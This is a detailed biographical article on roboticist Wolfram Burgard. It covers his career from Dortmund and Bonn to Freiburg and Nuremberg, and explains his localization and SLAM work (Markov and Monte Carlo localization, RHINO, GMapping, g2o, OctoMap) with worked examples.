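# Wolfram Burgard: a career in robotics from Bonn to Nuremberg

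## Who is Wolfram Burgard, and what posts has he held?

Wolfram Burgard (born 1961) is a German computer scientist who works on mobile robots and artificial intelligence. He is a professor at the University of Technology Nuremberg (UTN), a new Bavarian state university, and the founding chair of its computer science and AI department. He spent most of his career at the University of Freiburg, where he led the Autonomous Intelligent Systems (AIS) lab and won the Leibniz Prize, Germany's most prestigious research award.

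Roboticists know Burgard best for methods that let a robot locate itself and map its surroundings from imperfect sensor data. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, an international professional body, gave him its Pioneer Award in 2025. The society's *RAS 2025 ICRA Brochure* (2025) calls his contributions "foundational for applications like robotic logistics and self-driving cars".

### Localization, mapping and SLAM

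Localization means estimating a robot's position and heading on a map from its sensor readings. A robot with a floor plan can measure its distance to the nearest walls with a laser or ultrasound, then look for the spot on the plan that fits those distances. Counting wheel turns is a poor substitute because wheels slip and small errors add up. A robot whose heading is off by one degree is almost 90 centimetres off course after 50 metres.

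The task is harder when the robot's starting position is unknown, a problem roboticists call global localization. In a corridor with three identical doors, two, four and nine metres from the near end, a robot that detects a door beside it could be at any of the three. If it picks one and is wrong, it will misinterpret everything it detects afterwards. Burgard and his collaborators had the robot keep all the possibilities and assign each a probability, here one third. Together, these probabilities are the robot's belief. Suppose the robot then drives two metres towards the far end and detects a door again. If it started at the first door, it is now at the second, but if it started at either of the others, it should be beside bare wall. With a door detector that is right nine times in ten, the first possibility becomes nine times as likely as each of the others, and its probability rises from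 33 to 82 percent.

In *Humans learn* (2017), the University of Freiburg's portrait of Burgard, Petra Völzing describes the process in almost biological terms, with good hypotheses multiplying and poor ones dying out. The German Research Foundation, in a text reproduced on the university's page about the prizewinner, credits him with an efficient way of finding a robot's position and orientation without knowing where it starts. According to the foundation, such an approach had generally been considered unfeasible.

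Mapping is the reverse problem. If a robot's exact position is known, each distance it measures gives the location of an obstacle, and it can draw the map point by point. But a robot in an unknown building has neither a map to locate itself on nor a reliable position from which to draw one, so it has to do both jobs together. This is called simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM. Errors compound because a wrong position puts a wall in the wrong place, and the misplaced wall then throws off the next estimate of position. Returning to a familiar spot helps a great deal. If the robot recognizes the door where it began, but its position estimate puts that door a metre away, the difference shows how far it has drifted, and it can correct the whole loop.

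### Posts from Dortmund to Nuremberg

The dates below are those in Burgard's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), which he updated in January 2026.

| Dates | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| April 1987 | Diplom (equivalent to a master's degree) in computer science, with mathematics as minor | University of Dortmund |
| 1987–1990 | Doctoral student and research associate | University of Dortmund |
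| 1990–1991 | Doctoral student and research associate | University of Bonn |
| December 1991 | Doctorate in computer science | University of Bonn |
| 1991–1999 | Research scientist | University of Bonn |
| 1999–2006 | Associate professor | University of Freiburg |
| March–October 2002 | Research scholar | Carnegie Mellon University, Pittsburgh |
| 2006–2022 | Full professor | University of Freiburg |
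| January 2019–March 2021 | Vice president, automated driving technology and machine learning | Toyota Research Institute (TRI), California |
| 2022–today | Full professor; founding department chair since February 2022 | UTN |

Several of these posts overlapped. His 2002 stay at Carnegie Mellon fell within his Freiburg appointment, and he was an adjunct member of Carnegie Mellon's centre for automated learning from 2000 to 2005. His busiest year was probably 2019, when, by his own dates, he was a full professor at Freiburg, a vice president at TRI, president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society (March 2018 to December 2019) and spokesperson of BrainLinks-BrainTools, a large neurotechnology research cluster at Freiburg. Since 2023 he has been editor in chief of the Robotics and Automation Society's journal, *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*.

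Published accounts of Burgard's career differ in a few places. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society wrote in its 2025 brochure that he studied computer science at Bonn, which is almost certainly a mistake. Burgard lists his intermediate degree (1984), Diplom and Diplom thesis under Dortmund. The Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies, where he was a fellow, also gives Dortmund in *Prof. Dr. Wolfram Burgard*, and only his doctorate came from Bonn.

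Burgard became an associate professor at the University of Freiburg in 1999 and a full professor there in 2006. A short biography published by the university, and credited to the state's science ministry, omits the 1999 appointment and his eight years of research at Bonn. It goes from his doctorate to Carnegie Mellon and then to the offer of a chair in 2006, so a reader would conclude that he came to Freiburg that year, perhaps straight from Pittsburgh.

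It is less clear when Burgard left Freiburg. On his old Freiburg home page, *Prof. Dr. Wolfram Burgard*, he writes that he was professor there from June 1999 until February 2021. The society's brochure also gives 2021, and his FRIAS fellowship ended that same February, so the date is unlikely to be a typo. But in his CV, Burgard lists the Freiburg professorship as running to 2022. He also lists himself as spokesperson of the BrainLinks-BrainTools centre, the cluster's successor, until January 2022, and names no other employer between leaving TRI in March 2021 and starting in Nuremberg. The University of Technology Nuremberg's *Background Information* gives his start date there as 1 February 2022, directly after his role as spokesperson ended. On balance, 2022 seems the better date for the end of the professorship, though it remains uncertain what changed in February 2021.

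A smaller discrepancy concerns his present post. The University of Technology Nuremberg calls him founding chair of the Department of Computer Science & Artificial Intelligence in the background sheet, but founding chair of the "Department Engineering" in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. These are probably two names for one department, since the computer science department is to combine all the engineering disciplines, according to the background sheet.

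### Logic programs, coal mines and the turn to robots

Burgard's training had little to do with robots. His 1987 Diplom thesis was about PROSPERT, an expert system for designing chemical processes. Expert systems, the leading commercial form of AI in the 1980s, are programs that store a specialist's knowledge, usually as if-then rules, and draw conclusions from it.

Armin B. Cremers supervised Burgard's doctorate. Cremers, a mathematician and computer scientist, held the chair for information systems at Dortmund and had founded a centre for expert systems there. In 1990 he moved to Bonn to lead a research group in artificial intelligence. Burgard moved from Dortmund to Bonn the same year, very likely with his supervisor. Cremers also supervised the doctorates of Dieter Fox and Sebastian Thrun, who later became Burgard's closest collaborators in robotics.

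The University of Technology Nuremberg (UTN) and Burgard's own record give different subjects for his 1991 dissertation. According to UTN, it emphasized combining robotics and AI and developing new approaches for mobile robots. The 163-page thesis, *Goal-directed forward chaining for logic programs*, is about a way of drawing conclusions from rules. It belongs to logic programming, a branch of computer science in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them.

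As an example of what the title means, suppose a program holds four facts about one-way tunnels: A leads to B, B to C, D to E, and E to F. Under its two rules, a place is reachable from another if a tunnel leads directly there, or to a third place from which it is reachable. The user wants to know which places are reachable from A.

Forward chaining starts from the facts and applies the rules until they produce nothing new. It yields six conclusions (A to B, B to C, A to C, and the same pattern for D, E and F), but only two of them answer the question. With thousands of tunnels, it wastes an enormous amount of work. Backward chaining starts from the question. To find what is reachable from A, the program searches for what is reachable from B, and then from C. It never examines D, E or F. But if there is also a tunnel from C back to A, a simple backward chainer cycles through A, B and C forever.

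Goal-directed forward chaining is meant to combine the advantages of both. The program uses the question to mark the places that could matter, first A, then B because a tunnel leads there from A, then C. It then reasons forward from the facts, but only about marked places. In the original network it draws three conclusions instead of six, and a loop in the tunnels causes no problem because the program stops as soon as it finds nothing new.

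Hinkelmann and Hintze (1994), in *Computing Cost Estimates for Proof Strategies*, treat this as one of four standard ways to run a logic program and work out how to estimate the effort each will take. They get the marking by first rewriting the program's rules with a technique called Generalized Magic Sets. Burgard's procedure may have been different. The subtitle of his later chapter, *Goal-Directed Forward Chaining* (1995), describes a "tuple-oriented bottom-up approach". Bottom-up is another term for forward chaining, and a tuple is a single row in a table of facts, which suggests a method that works through facts one by one, whereas a database system would process whole tables. He was already concerned with speed when he presented an earlier paper, *Efficiency Considerations on Goal-Directed Chaining for Logic Programs* (1990).

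A paper from before the thesis and a chapter from after it are on the same subject, so UTN's description cannot be right as it stands. The university has probably mixed up the doctorate with Burgard's later research on mobile robots at Bonn.

His applied work at the time was in mining. From 1990 to 1992 he had a project for the mining company Ruhrkohle Bergbau AG on planning the lighting of hard-coal mines. In 1996 he published papers with Cremers, Fox and others on monitoring carbon monoxide in coal mines and on using logic programming tools to detect fires there, and in 1998 another on detecting fires early by predicting carbon monoxide levels.

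According to Völzing's 2017 University of Freiburg portrait, Burgard began in software technology, came into contact with robots through his work, took to them at once and changed fields. The reason he gave her was that it is "a whole lot of fun" to write programs that do something in the physical world. "Software technology" is a loose but accurate label for his thesis on logic programs. Cremers had set up a research network on knowledge-based software technology in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, and Burgard's early work would have fitted comfortably under that heading.

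Völzing gives no date for the change, but Burgard's CV narrows it down. The CV first mentions a robot in 1994, with second place in an office-cleaning event at the mobile robot competition of AAAI, the American AI association. The next summer, *AI Magazine* carried an article on the mobile robot RHINO by Burgard, Cremers, Fox, Thrun and four others. So the change came within about three years of the doctorate. It was more gradual than the portrait implies, since the chapter on forward chaining came out in the same year as the RHINO article and the fire-detection papers came later. By 1996 Burgard was head of Bonn's research laboratory for autonomous mobile systems, and in 1997 he and his colleagues used RHINO as a tour guide in a Bonn museum.

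## What did he and his colleagues achieve at Bonn?

Burgard and his colleagues at Bonn developed a way for a robot to find its position precisely enough to drive through a crowded museum, and they tested it in public in 1997. They did much of the work with Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Thrun was there by the time of the museum project, Fox moved there around the time he finished his Bonn doctorate in December 1998, and Frank Dellaert, also at Carnegie Mellon, became a co-author in 1999. The University of Bonn's press release *RHINO-Team zweifach ausgezeichnet* (1998) names Cremers, Burgard's former thesis supervisor, as leader of the group. Burgard lists himself as head of the research lab in the same years, so he probably ran it from day to day under Cremers.

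### Markov localization

The group's starting point was Markov localization, a way of updating a robot's belief each time it senses or moves. A position l has three parts, the two coordinates on the floor plan and the direction the robot faces, and Bel(l) is the probability that the robot is at l. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (2011), in *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments*, an article they wrote in 1999, reduce the method to two formulas. The first applies when a sensor reading s arrives:

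Bel(l) = α P(s|l) Bel(l)

On the right, Bel(l) is the old belief and P(s|l) is the chance of getting the reading s at position l. The program multiplies the two for every position on the map. The products no longer add up to one, so it scales them all by the same number, α, to make them add up to one again.

The second formula applies when the robot's wheel counters register a movement a:

Bel(l) = ∫ P(l|a,l') Bel(l') dl'

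Here l' is a position where the robot may have been before it moved. The program takes the old probability of each l', multiplies it by the chance that the movement a would have brought the robot from l' to l, and adds up the results. Movement spreads the probability over more positions, and sensor readings usually concentrate it again.

Suppose a robot is in a looped corridor divided into ten cells, with doors at cells 2, 3 and 7. Its sensor reports a door with probability 0.8 at a door and 0.1 elsewhere. The robot's starting position is unknown, so each cell starts with a probability of 1/10.

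The robot detects a door. Each door cell gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and each of the other seven gets 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for a total of 0.31. Dividing by that total gives 8/31 for each door cell and 1/31 for each of the others. The robot then moves exactly one cell forward, which shifts every probability forward by one cell. It detects a door again.

| Cell | After the first door | After the move | After the second door |
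|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/31 | 1/31 | 1/101 |
| 2 (door) | 8/31 | 1/31 | 8/101 |
| 3 (door) | 8/31 | 8/31 | 64/101 |
| 4 | 1/31 | 8/31 | 8/101 |
| 5 | 1/31 | 1/31 | 1/101 |
| 6 | 1/31 | 1/31 | 1/101 |
| 7 (door) | 8/31 | 1/31 | 8/101 |
| 8 | 1/31 | 8/31 | 8/101 |
| 9 | 1/31 | 1/31 | 1/101 |
| 10 | 1/31 | 1/31 | 1/101 |

The probability that the robot is in cell 3 ends at 64/101, about 63 percent, because that cell has the only door with another door one cell behind it. Cells 2, 4, 7 and 8 each fit one of the two readings and end at about 8 percent each. If the robot's wheels were less reliable, and it stayed put one time in ten and went a cell too far one time in ten, the probability for cell 3 would be 55 percent.

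Burgard's group did not invent this method. In 1995 and 1996 three other teams, led by Illah Nourbakhsh, by Reid Simmons and Sven Koenig, and by Leslie Kaelbling, published versions for robots in office corridors. Their coarse maps represented the robot's position as a place, such as a junction or doorway, and its heading as one of only four directions. The older alternative, the Kalman filter, was fast and accurate, but it describes the robot's position as a single best guess with a margin of error, so it cannot represent a robot that might be at any of three doors.

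Burgard, Fox and two colleagues first published Bonn's contribution in 1996. Their method divides the whole floor into a fine grid and uses raw distance measurements, so the robot does not need to recognize landmarks first. For every cell, the program uses the map to calculate how far away the nearest obstacle should be and compares that with the measured distance. The team fitted the expected error to eleven million measurements from the robot's normal operation.

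With cells of 15 centimetres and steps of two degrees, a grid covering a hall 30 metres square has 7.2 million possible positions, far too many for a computer of the time to update with every reading. Two shortcuts made the grid workable. The program calculated the expected distances in advance and looked them up in a table, which Fox and colleagues found was ten times as fast. It also stopped updating cells whose probability had become negligible. Once the robot had worked out where it was, generally less than 5 percent of the grid still needed updating.

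### RHINO in the museum

RHINO gave tours of the Deutsches Museum Bonn on six days in 1997 (29 May to 1 June and 1 and 2 July), according to the University of Bonn's *A Guide to the Internet Tourguide Interface*. It weighed about 300 pounds and moved at up to 80 centimetres a second among exhibits that were often expensive and fragile.

Many of the obstacles were invisible to RHINO's sensors. Burgard, Cremers and colleagues (1999), in *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot*, describe glass cases that light-based sensors could not detect and that were too smooth for ultrasound to detect reliably. Some exhibits stood on metal plates below the robot's lowest sensor, and there was a staircase nearby. The team spent about a week drawing a map by hand, then marked the hidden obstacles on it. The software used RHINO's estimated position to calculate how far away these obstacles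 were and treated the distances as extra sensor readings.

RHINO then chose a speed and a rate of turn four times a second. It considered only combinations that the motors could reach in the next quarter of a second, and ruled out any that would make a collision inevitable. Among the rest, it favoured speed, progress towards the goal and open space ahead. Fox, Burgard and Thrun had published this procedure, the dynamic window approach, in 1997. In the museum, it depended on an accurate estimate of the robot's position. RHINO had a safety margin of 30 centimetres, so a method that located it only to the nearest metre would have been useless.

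More than a hundred visitors sometimes surrounded RHINO, and many wanted to defeat it. They blocked its way for long periods, tried to push it towards the staircase, or lined up to look like a wall to its sensors. The team decided that safety must not depend on people's cooperation, so they added imaginary obstacles to the map to keep RHINO in its permitted area however hard the crowd pressed. If people or stray stools blocked a passage, the software added the blockage to the map and planned a detour.

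The 1999 article also describes a more cautious way of handling the invisible obstacles. When the robot's position is uncertain, the software uses a distance that is 99 percent likely to be shorter than the real one. Burgard, Cremers and colleagues (1998) state in *The Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot* that this rule was not ready in time to protect the museum's glass cases. RHINO instead relied on its single most likely position, a shortcut that the same team later described as brittle.

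### Filtering out the crowd

A line of visitors can make Markov localization fail, because the method assumes that only the robot's position and random noise affect its readings. People who stand in front of the robot for a minute violate that assumption. Each scan of them raises the probability of positions next to walls, and because the formula multiplies the evidence from successive scans, the estimate eventually settles on a position beside a wall when the robot is actually facing people.

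RHINO's remedy was a filter based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ Bel(l) log Bel(l)

H is zero when all the probability is on one position and grows as the probability spreads out. For each distance measurement, the program calculated H before and after using it, and discarded the measurement if H went up.

This rule is risky because it discards any reading that disagrees with what the robot already believes. The discarded readings mostly come from people if the belief is right, but if it is wrong, they may be the ones that would correct it. In the museum the team therefore also used some randomly chosen readings. They later developed a better filter, based on the fact that a person in front of a wall can only make a measured distance shorter. It discards a reading that is more than 99 percent likely to be shorter than the map predicts.

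Fox and colleagues compared the filters on recordings from RHINO's busiest hours, when people corrupted more than half the readings for long stretches. In a second test, they shifted the robot's position in the data at random moments to simulate someone picking it up and turning it round. The table gives the share of time the robot was lost.

| Test | No filter | Entropy filter | Distance filter |
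|---|---|---|---|
| Busy museum | 26.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Busy museum with sudden shifts | 39.5% | 72.8% | 7.8% |

The researchers took the true path in these tests to be an average of the program's own estimates, which they checked by eye. That is a weak standard for judging small differences, but it hardly matters when the gap is between 27 percent and 1 percent. The second row is more worrying for RHINO's filter, which did worse than no filter once the robot was badly wrong about its position.

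RHINO also used the readings that the filter rejected to locate people, even those standing still, so it could sound its horn at anyone in its way. Visitors kept stepping in front of it to hear the horn again.

### What the museum trial showed

Over the six days, RHINO ran for about 47 hours and covered 18.6 kilometres. It served 2,400 requests from more than 2,000 museum visitors and another 2,000 or so people who steered it over the web. It failed to meet six requests, five of them because of scheduled battery changes. *Statistics* (Burgard, 1997) reports that web visitors requested 1,265 destinations in the first four days and that the robot reached 1,261 of them.

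There were six collisions, all at low speed and without damage. Only one was a software fault. After its ultrasound sensors had failed for a while, RHINO's estimated position was about 30 centimetres off, and it touched a metal plate in the middle of the museum that it could not detect. Burgard and colleagues attributed the others to hardware failures, usually because they had not changed the batteries in time, and to gaps in the hand-drawn map. The figures are impressive for 1997, even though the team was on hand throughout and fixed the map as problems came up.

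The best-known figure, a rise of more than 50 percent in museum attendance, has the weakest support. The researchers credit the robot with the increase in their summary, but in the results they cite the museum's director as the source of the claim. They give no visitor counts and don't separate the robot's effect from that of publicity or the time of year.

Most of the visitors they interviewed cared more about how RHINO interacted with them than about how well it found its way. One evening when the museum was closed, the robot drove so fast between exhibits that web users, who received a new picture every 15 seconds, rarely saw it move, and some doubted that it was real. The team cut its top speed to 30 centimetres a second.

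RHINO's tour planning was close to Burgard's doctoral work on logic programs. It used GOLOG, a logic-based language from the University of Toronto that turns a request, such as to see two exhibits, into a sequence of actions. GOLOG was designed on the assumption that every action succeeds, but a visitor may walk off without pressing a button. Dirk Hähnel, Burgard and Gerhard Lakemeyer therefore wrote GOLEX, which carried out the plan, detected failures and started replanning when requests changed. Their paper on GOLEX won a prize of 1,000 marks for the best paper at the German AI conference in 1998. The main RHINO paper won the Outstanding Paper Award at that year's AAAI conference, from more than 450 submissions, according to the University of Bonn.

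Burgard calls RHINO "the first interactive mobile tour-guide robot" in VideoLectures' *Wolfram Burgard*, a profile in his own words. Ian Horswill's robot Polly had already shown visitors round the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Burgard and his colleagues credit Horswill with the idea. Polly could not update its map, avoid obstacles it couldn't detect or recover once it was thoroughly lost. Burgard's team had also run a prototype guide in their own university building. It is debatable whether the word "interactive" rules out Polly. The claim is safer if it is about museums, since the team's survey of earlier work includes no mobile museum guide.

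In autumn 1998 the Bonn and Carnegie Mellon researchers took Minerva, a successor to RHINO, to the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History in Washington. Minerva had a face and simulated moods, and it learned by trial and error how to attract people. It used the new distance filter. Over 13 days it travelled 44 kilometres at up to 1.63 metres a second, twice RHINO's top speed.

### Monte Carlo localization

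The grid was still inefficient because it used the same amount of memory for every patch of floor, whether or not the robot could plausibly be there. When RHINO was completely lost, a single laser scan took about 20 seconds to process. In May 1999, *Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots*, by Dellaert, Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1999), replaced the grid with a particle filter. The same four developed the method further in a second paper that year, with Fox as first author.

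Each particle is a weighted guess at the robot's position and heading. In the ten-cell corridor, 1,000 particles would start evenly spread, about 100 to a cell. When the robot detects a door, the program multiplies each particle's weight by 0.8 if it is at a door and by 0.1 if it isn't. When the robot moves, the program draws 1,000 new particles from the old ones, with heavier particles more likely to be drawn, and moves each one forward with a little random error. About 258 now come from each door cell and 32 from each of the others. After the robot detects the second door, the particles in cell 3 have about 63 percent of the weight, as on the grid.

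In the second paper, *Monte Carlo Localization* (1999), Fox, Burgard and colleagues also varied the number of particles. Their program kept drawing particles until the total weight passed a threshold. It needed only a few when they fit the latest reading well, but many more when the reading was unexpected, because each particle then had little weight.

They tested the particle filter on recordings from real robots, under the time limits the robots would have faced. It worked best with between 1,000 and 5,000 particles. To match its accuracy, the grid needed four-centimetre cells, but cells smaller than eight centimetres made it too slow for real use. Even with 20-centimetre cells, the grid used ten times as much memory as 5,000 particles. While the robot was still searching for its position, the grid needed up to 120 seconds to process a scan and the particle filter less than three. Once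 the robot knew its position, both were about equally fast.

The hardest test was a 700-metre drive using only Minerva's camera, which pointed at the museum's ceiling. The particle filter's position estimate was sometimes more than a metre off but recovered. The grid method quickly lost track of the robot, though Fox and colleagues found that it would have succeeded with unlimited computing power. The particle filter's main advantage was therefore speed, which improved accuracy by letting the robot use more of its readings.

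The new method could fail when no particle was near the robot's true position, because the program then had nothing to multiply. The 1999 version therefore scattered a few random particles at every step. Surprisingly, the method also got worse with very accurate sensors. With a perfect sensor, only a particle at exactly the right spot would fit the reading, and a random particle would almost never be there. Thrun, Fox and colleagues (2000), in *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots*, thought the random particles mathematically questionable. They instead drew some particles from the latest sensor reading, then checked them against the robot's earlier position estimate and movement. That version worked with as few as 50 particles, but the program needed a quick way to find the places that could have produced a reading, which for laser scans it had to learn from data beforehand.

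Fox and colleagues trace the methods underlying particle filters to the 1970s and cite their rediscovery in the 1990s by researchers in target tracking, statistics and computer vision. The four's contribution was to apply particle filters to robot localization. By the end of 2000, according to Thrun and colleagues, several other teams had already adopted and extended the approach, partly because it was easy to program. The paper with Fox as first author received the AAAI Classic Paper Award in 2017, as Synced's *Monte Carlo Localization* (2017) records.

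## What did he build at Freiburg, and what was he honoured for?

At Freiburg, Burgard built up the AIS lab, which he led from June 1999. The lab worked mainly on SLAM, and other robotics groups have adopted its mapping methods and free software. He received his most important honour of those years, the 2009 Leibniz Prize, mainly for his work on localization, which he had begun in Bonn.

The lab's projects listed in Burgard's CV include robots for museums and trade fairs, a miniature helicopter, hospital transport robots, robots for exploring archaeological sites, and a farming project that combined flying and driving machines. The European Union funded at least 15 of the lab's projects. Burgard writes on his old Freiburg home page that in 2008 the group had a car find its way through a complex parking garage and park itself.

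### Why mapping is harder than localization

A robot with a finished map has to work out only three numbers: its two coordinates and its heading. Without a map, it must also work out which patches of floor are free and which are occupied. If the patches are five centimetres wide, an area 40 metres square has 640,000 of them. No computer could hold enough particles to cover every combination of 640,000 unknowns.

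Kevin Murphy, Arnaud Doucet and colleagues had found a way round this by splitting the problem in two:

p(x, m | z, u) = p(m | x, z) · p(x | z, u)

Here x is the robot's whole path, m the map, z the sensor readings and u the movements the wheel counters recorded. The left side is the probability of a path and a map together. The right side is the probability of the map if the path is known, multiplied by the probability of the path. The first factor is easy to calculate because it takes the robot's positions as known. Each particle therefore only has to represent a possible path, and the program draws a separate map for each one. Statisticians call this split Rao-Blackwellization.

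The method has two drawbacks. Each particle needs its own map, so a hundred particles take a lot of memory and computing time. The program also has to resample now and then, replacing particles of low weight with copies of heavier ones, and it may discard the particle with the right path. This is a particular danger on a long loop, where a slightly wrong path can look as good as the right one until the robot returns to its starting point.

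### GMapping

Grisetti, Stachniss and Burgard, in *Improved Techniques for Grid Mapping with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters* (2007), reduced both problems. They released their program as GMapping.

Their first improvement was to make better guesses. Most earlier programs moved each particle by the distance the wheel counters recorded, plus a random error. But a laser scanner is far more precise than wheel counters. If the wheel counters narrow the robot's position to a square 20 centimetres wide, while the latest scan fits the map only within a square two centimetres wide, only about one guess in a hundred will land in the smaller square and the rest will be wasted.

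GMapping uses the scan before it guesses. Whenever the robot has driven half a metre or turned 25 degrees, the program goes through these steps for every particle:

1. It adds the movement from the wheel counters to the particle's last position.
2. Starting from there, it shifts and turns the new scan until it fits the particle's own map as well as possible. This is called scan matching.
3. It tries out a set of positions close to the best fit. The score of each is the chance of getting the scan there, multiplied by the chance that the registered movement would have brought the robot there.
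4. From the scores it calculates an average position and a spread, and draws the particle's new position at random from the corresponding bell curve.
5. It multiplies the particle's weight by the sum of the scores, so a particle loses weight relative to the others if its map fits the scan badly.
6. It adds the scan to the particle's map.

If step 2 finds no good fit, the program falls back on the wheel counters. This was rare in the tests. It happened once at MIT, when someone walked right in front of the robot in a corridor made mostly of glass, and once on the Freiburg campus, in a car park emptied by construction work, where the laser had almost nothing to hit.

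The wheel counters also matter in step 3. Grisetti and colleagues simulated a long corridor and a laser with a range of only four metres. The robot could rarely detect the corridor's end, so a scan fitted almost equally well anywhere along the corridor. Their previous version, which drew its guesses from the laser alone, got the layout right in half the runs, while the new one got it right in all of them.

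The second improvement was to resample less often. The program measures how uneven the weights are with a quantity called the effective sample size:

N_eff = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

The weights wᵢ add up to one. With four particles of equal weight, N_eff is 4. If one particle has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, N_eff is 1/0.52, or about 1.9. GMapping resamples only when N_eff falls below half the number of particles, which is 2 here, so it would resample only in the second case.

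N_eff usually falls slowly in unknown territory and hardly changes in familiar areas. It drops sharply when the robot closes a loop, because the new scan fits only some of the maps. The program therefore discards particles mainly when there is good evidence against them. On the MIT recording, which has several nested loops, it found the correct layout more often than a version that resampled at every step.

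The table shows how many particles GMapping and an earlier method by Dirk Hähnel and colleagues each needed to get the layout of a building or campus right in at least 60 percent of runs.

| Site | Area | GMapping | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Research Lab, Seattle | 28 × 28 m | 8 | 40 |
| Killian Court, MIT | 250 × 215 m | 60 | 400 |
| University of Freiburg campus | 250 × 250 m | 20 | 400 |

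People other than the three researchers judged GMapping's maps by eye in a blind test. Sixty percent is a low standard, and a dependable map needed more particles. At MIT, maps made with 60 particles sometimes showed a wall twice. Fixing this took 80 particles, which is still few for a 1.9-kilometre drive. An ordinary PC using 30 particles processed a 45-minute recording from the Intel lab in less than 30 minutes, so a robot could build its map while driving.

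Grisetti and colleagues credit Doucet's group with the rule for resampling. They also acknowledge that Michael Montemerlo and others had already used the latest reading to improve the guesses, but on maps of separate landmarks. Grisetti's team found a practical way to do this with detailed grid maps, for which no simple formula describes how well a scan fits. The method assumes flat ground. It also follows only one best fit per particle, so it could in theory underestimate the uncertainty in very cluttered places when the wheel data are poor, although the team never saw this with real robots.

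MRPT, an open-source robotics library, includes the 2007 method of sampling particles as one of its options for grid maps, but uses a different scan matcher.

### Graph-based SLAM and free software

A particle filter cannot bring back a path it has thrown away. Graph-based SLAM, which Feng Lu and Evangelos Milios proposed in 1997, avoids this by keeping the robot's past positions as points in a network. Each link between two points is a measurement of how far apart they are and in what direction. The program looks for the arrangement of points that minimizes

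F(x) = Σ eᵢⱼᵀ Ωᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ

where eᵢⱼ is the mismatch between the measurement linking points i and j and their places in the arrangement, and Ωᵢⱼ is larger the more precise the measurement is.

Suppose a robot drives ten metres along a corridor, drives another ten, and then returns to its starting point. Its wheel counters record only 19.4 metres for the return, which would leave it 60 centimetres short, but its laser shows that it is exactly where it began. If all three distance measurements are equally reliable, the best solution changes each by 20 centimetres, giving 9.8, 9.8 and 19.6 metres. If the return measurement has twice the variance of the others, it takes half the correction, giving 9.85, 9.85 and 19.7 metres. A real network may have thousands of points, and because headings are also involved, the program has to approach the solution in several rounds.

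In 2011 Rainer Kümmerle, Grisetti, Burgard and two colleagues published g2o, free software that solves such problems quickly. ORB-SLAM3, a well-known program for mapping with cameras, includes a version of g2o. The lab's other widely used program, OctoMap, makes three-dimensional maps. Armin Hornung, Kai Wurm, Maren Bennewitz, Stachniss and Burgard described it in a 2013 article. OctoMap divides space into cubes and splits a cube into eight smaller ones only where it needs more detail. A cube 12.8 metres wide contains about 2.1 million ten-centimetre cubes, but if the whole space is known to be empty, OctoMap can store it as a single entry. It also distinguishes empty space from space the robot has not yet observed, which is important for planning a safe path. MoveIt, a standard software package for controlling robot arms, can use OctoMap to keep track of obstacles.

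### Two textbooks

Burgard co-wrote two textbooks, both published by MIT Press in 2005. *Probabilistic Robotics*, with Thrun and Fox, is about perception and control under uncertainty. Its title also names the approach behind most of his work, in which a robot reasons with probabilities over many possible states of the world instead of committing to one. *Principles of Robot Motion* is broader and includes path planning as well as localization and mapping. Burgard was one of its seven authors and Howie Choset was listed first, so Burgard's share was probably smaller.

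### Obelix and the mountain

On 21 August 2012 a robot called Obelix drove from the engineering campus to the Bertoldsbrunnen, a fountain in the centre of Freiburg. The team measured the route at 3.3 kilometres, while SICK, which made the robot's laser scanners, gives four kilometres. The Local's *Robot can do shopping* (2012) describes a very slow trip, with three students accompanying the robot. Obelix steered round obstacles without their help, but it could not manage steps.

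A city centre required a far bigger map than RHINO's museum, and unlike the museum floor, the ground could be dangerous. Freiburg's old streets have narrow open water channels, the *Bächle*, in which a wheel can get stuck. One of the robot's three scanners therefore pointed steeply downwards to detect channels and kerbs, and the planning software took the type of terrain into account when choosing a path.

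Obelix came out of EUROPA, a European project that Freiburg led and that received more than six million euros over three years, according to The Local. The project was separate from the grant Burgard received from the European Research Council in 2010, although the University of Freiburg's 2017 portrait of him, part of a series about such grants, opens with the robot's drive. The project's flyer, *European Robotic Pedestrian Assistant*, names Burgard and Stachniss as contacts and lists partners that include the University of Oxford, RWTH Aachen University and the Swiss company BlueBotics.

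The 2010 grant provided 2.5 million euros over five years for a project called LiveNav. The project aimed to have a robot find its own way along forest paths on Schauinsland, a mountain just outside Freiburg. In 2015 an off-road robot drove itself from the car park at the cable car's top station to the observation tower on the summit.

Before that, the robot kept getting lost because it relied on a stored map, and a forest path looks very different in snow than in summer. Burgard's team took many thousands of pictures of the route in different seasons, at different times of day and from different angles. When the robot went wrong, they worked out where and why, then added the pictures it lacked, such as a winter view of a particular spot. This approach is reasonable for a single route but would be laborious for a whole country, since someone would have to photograph every road in every season.

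Burgard told the university in 2017 that his lab's methods were "still the gold standard" and that many car companies and their suppliers used his algorithms. He also said he wanted robots to learn to navigate without maps, using neural networks that turn sensor data directly into movement, but that his team was still far from achieving this.

### BrainLinks-BrainTools and the doctoral students

From October 2012 to the end of 2019, Burgard was also spokesperson of the neurotechnology cluster BrainLinks-BrainTools, which the German Research Foundation (DFG) funded. In February 2017 the University of Freiburg opened a robotics centre, which it announced in *Intelligent, Clever, and with Moral Behavior* (2017). The new building housed Burgard's lab, the robot Obelix, the cluster, a new professorship in neurorobotics and a graduate school for robotics.

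Burgard's CV of January 2026 lists 65 doctoral graduates. The first was Hähnel in 2004, who had already worked with him in Bonn and whose mapping method was later the benchmark for GMapping. Ten finished in 2020, more than in any other year, although Burgard was then also a vice president at TRI. Nine have graduated since 2023, after his move to Nuremberg.

Several of them have become research leaders. Bennewitz (2005) is a professor at Bonn, where she works on humanoid robots. Rudolph Triebel (2007) went on to lead a department at the German Aerospace Center. Abhinav Valada (2019) stayed in Freiburg, where he became a professor of robot learning.

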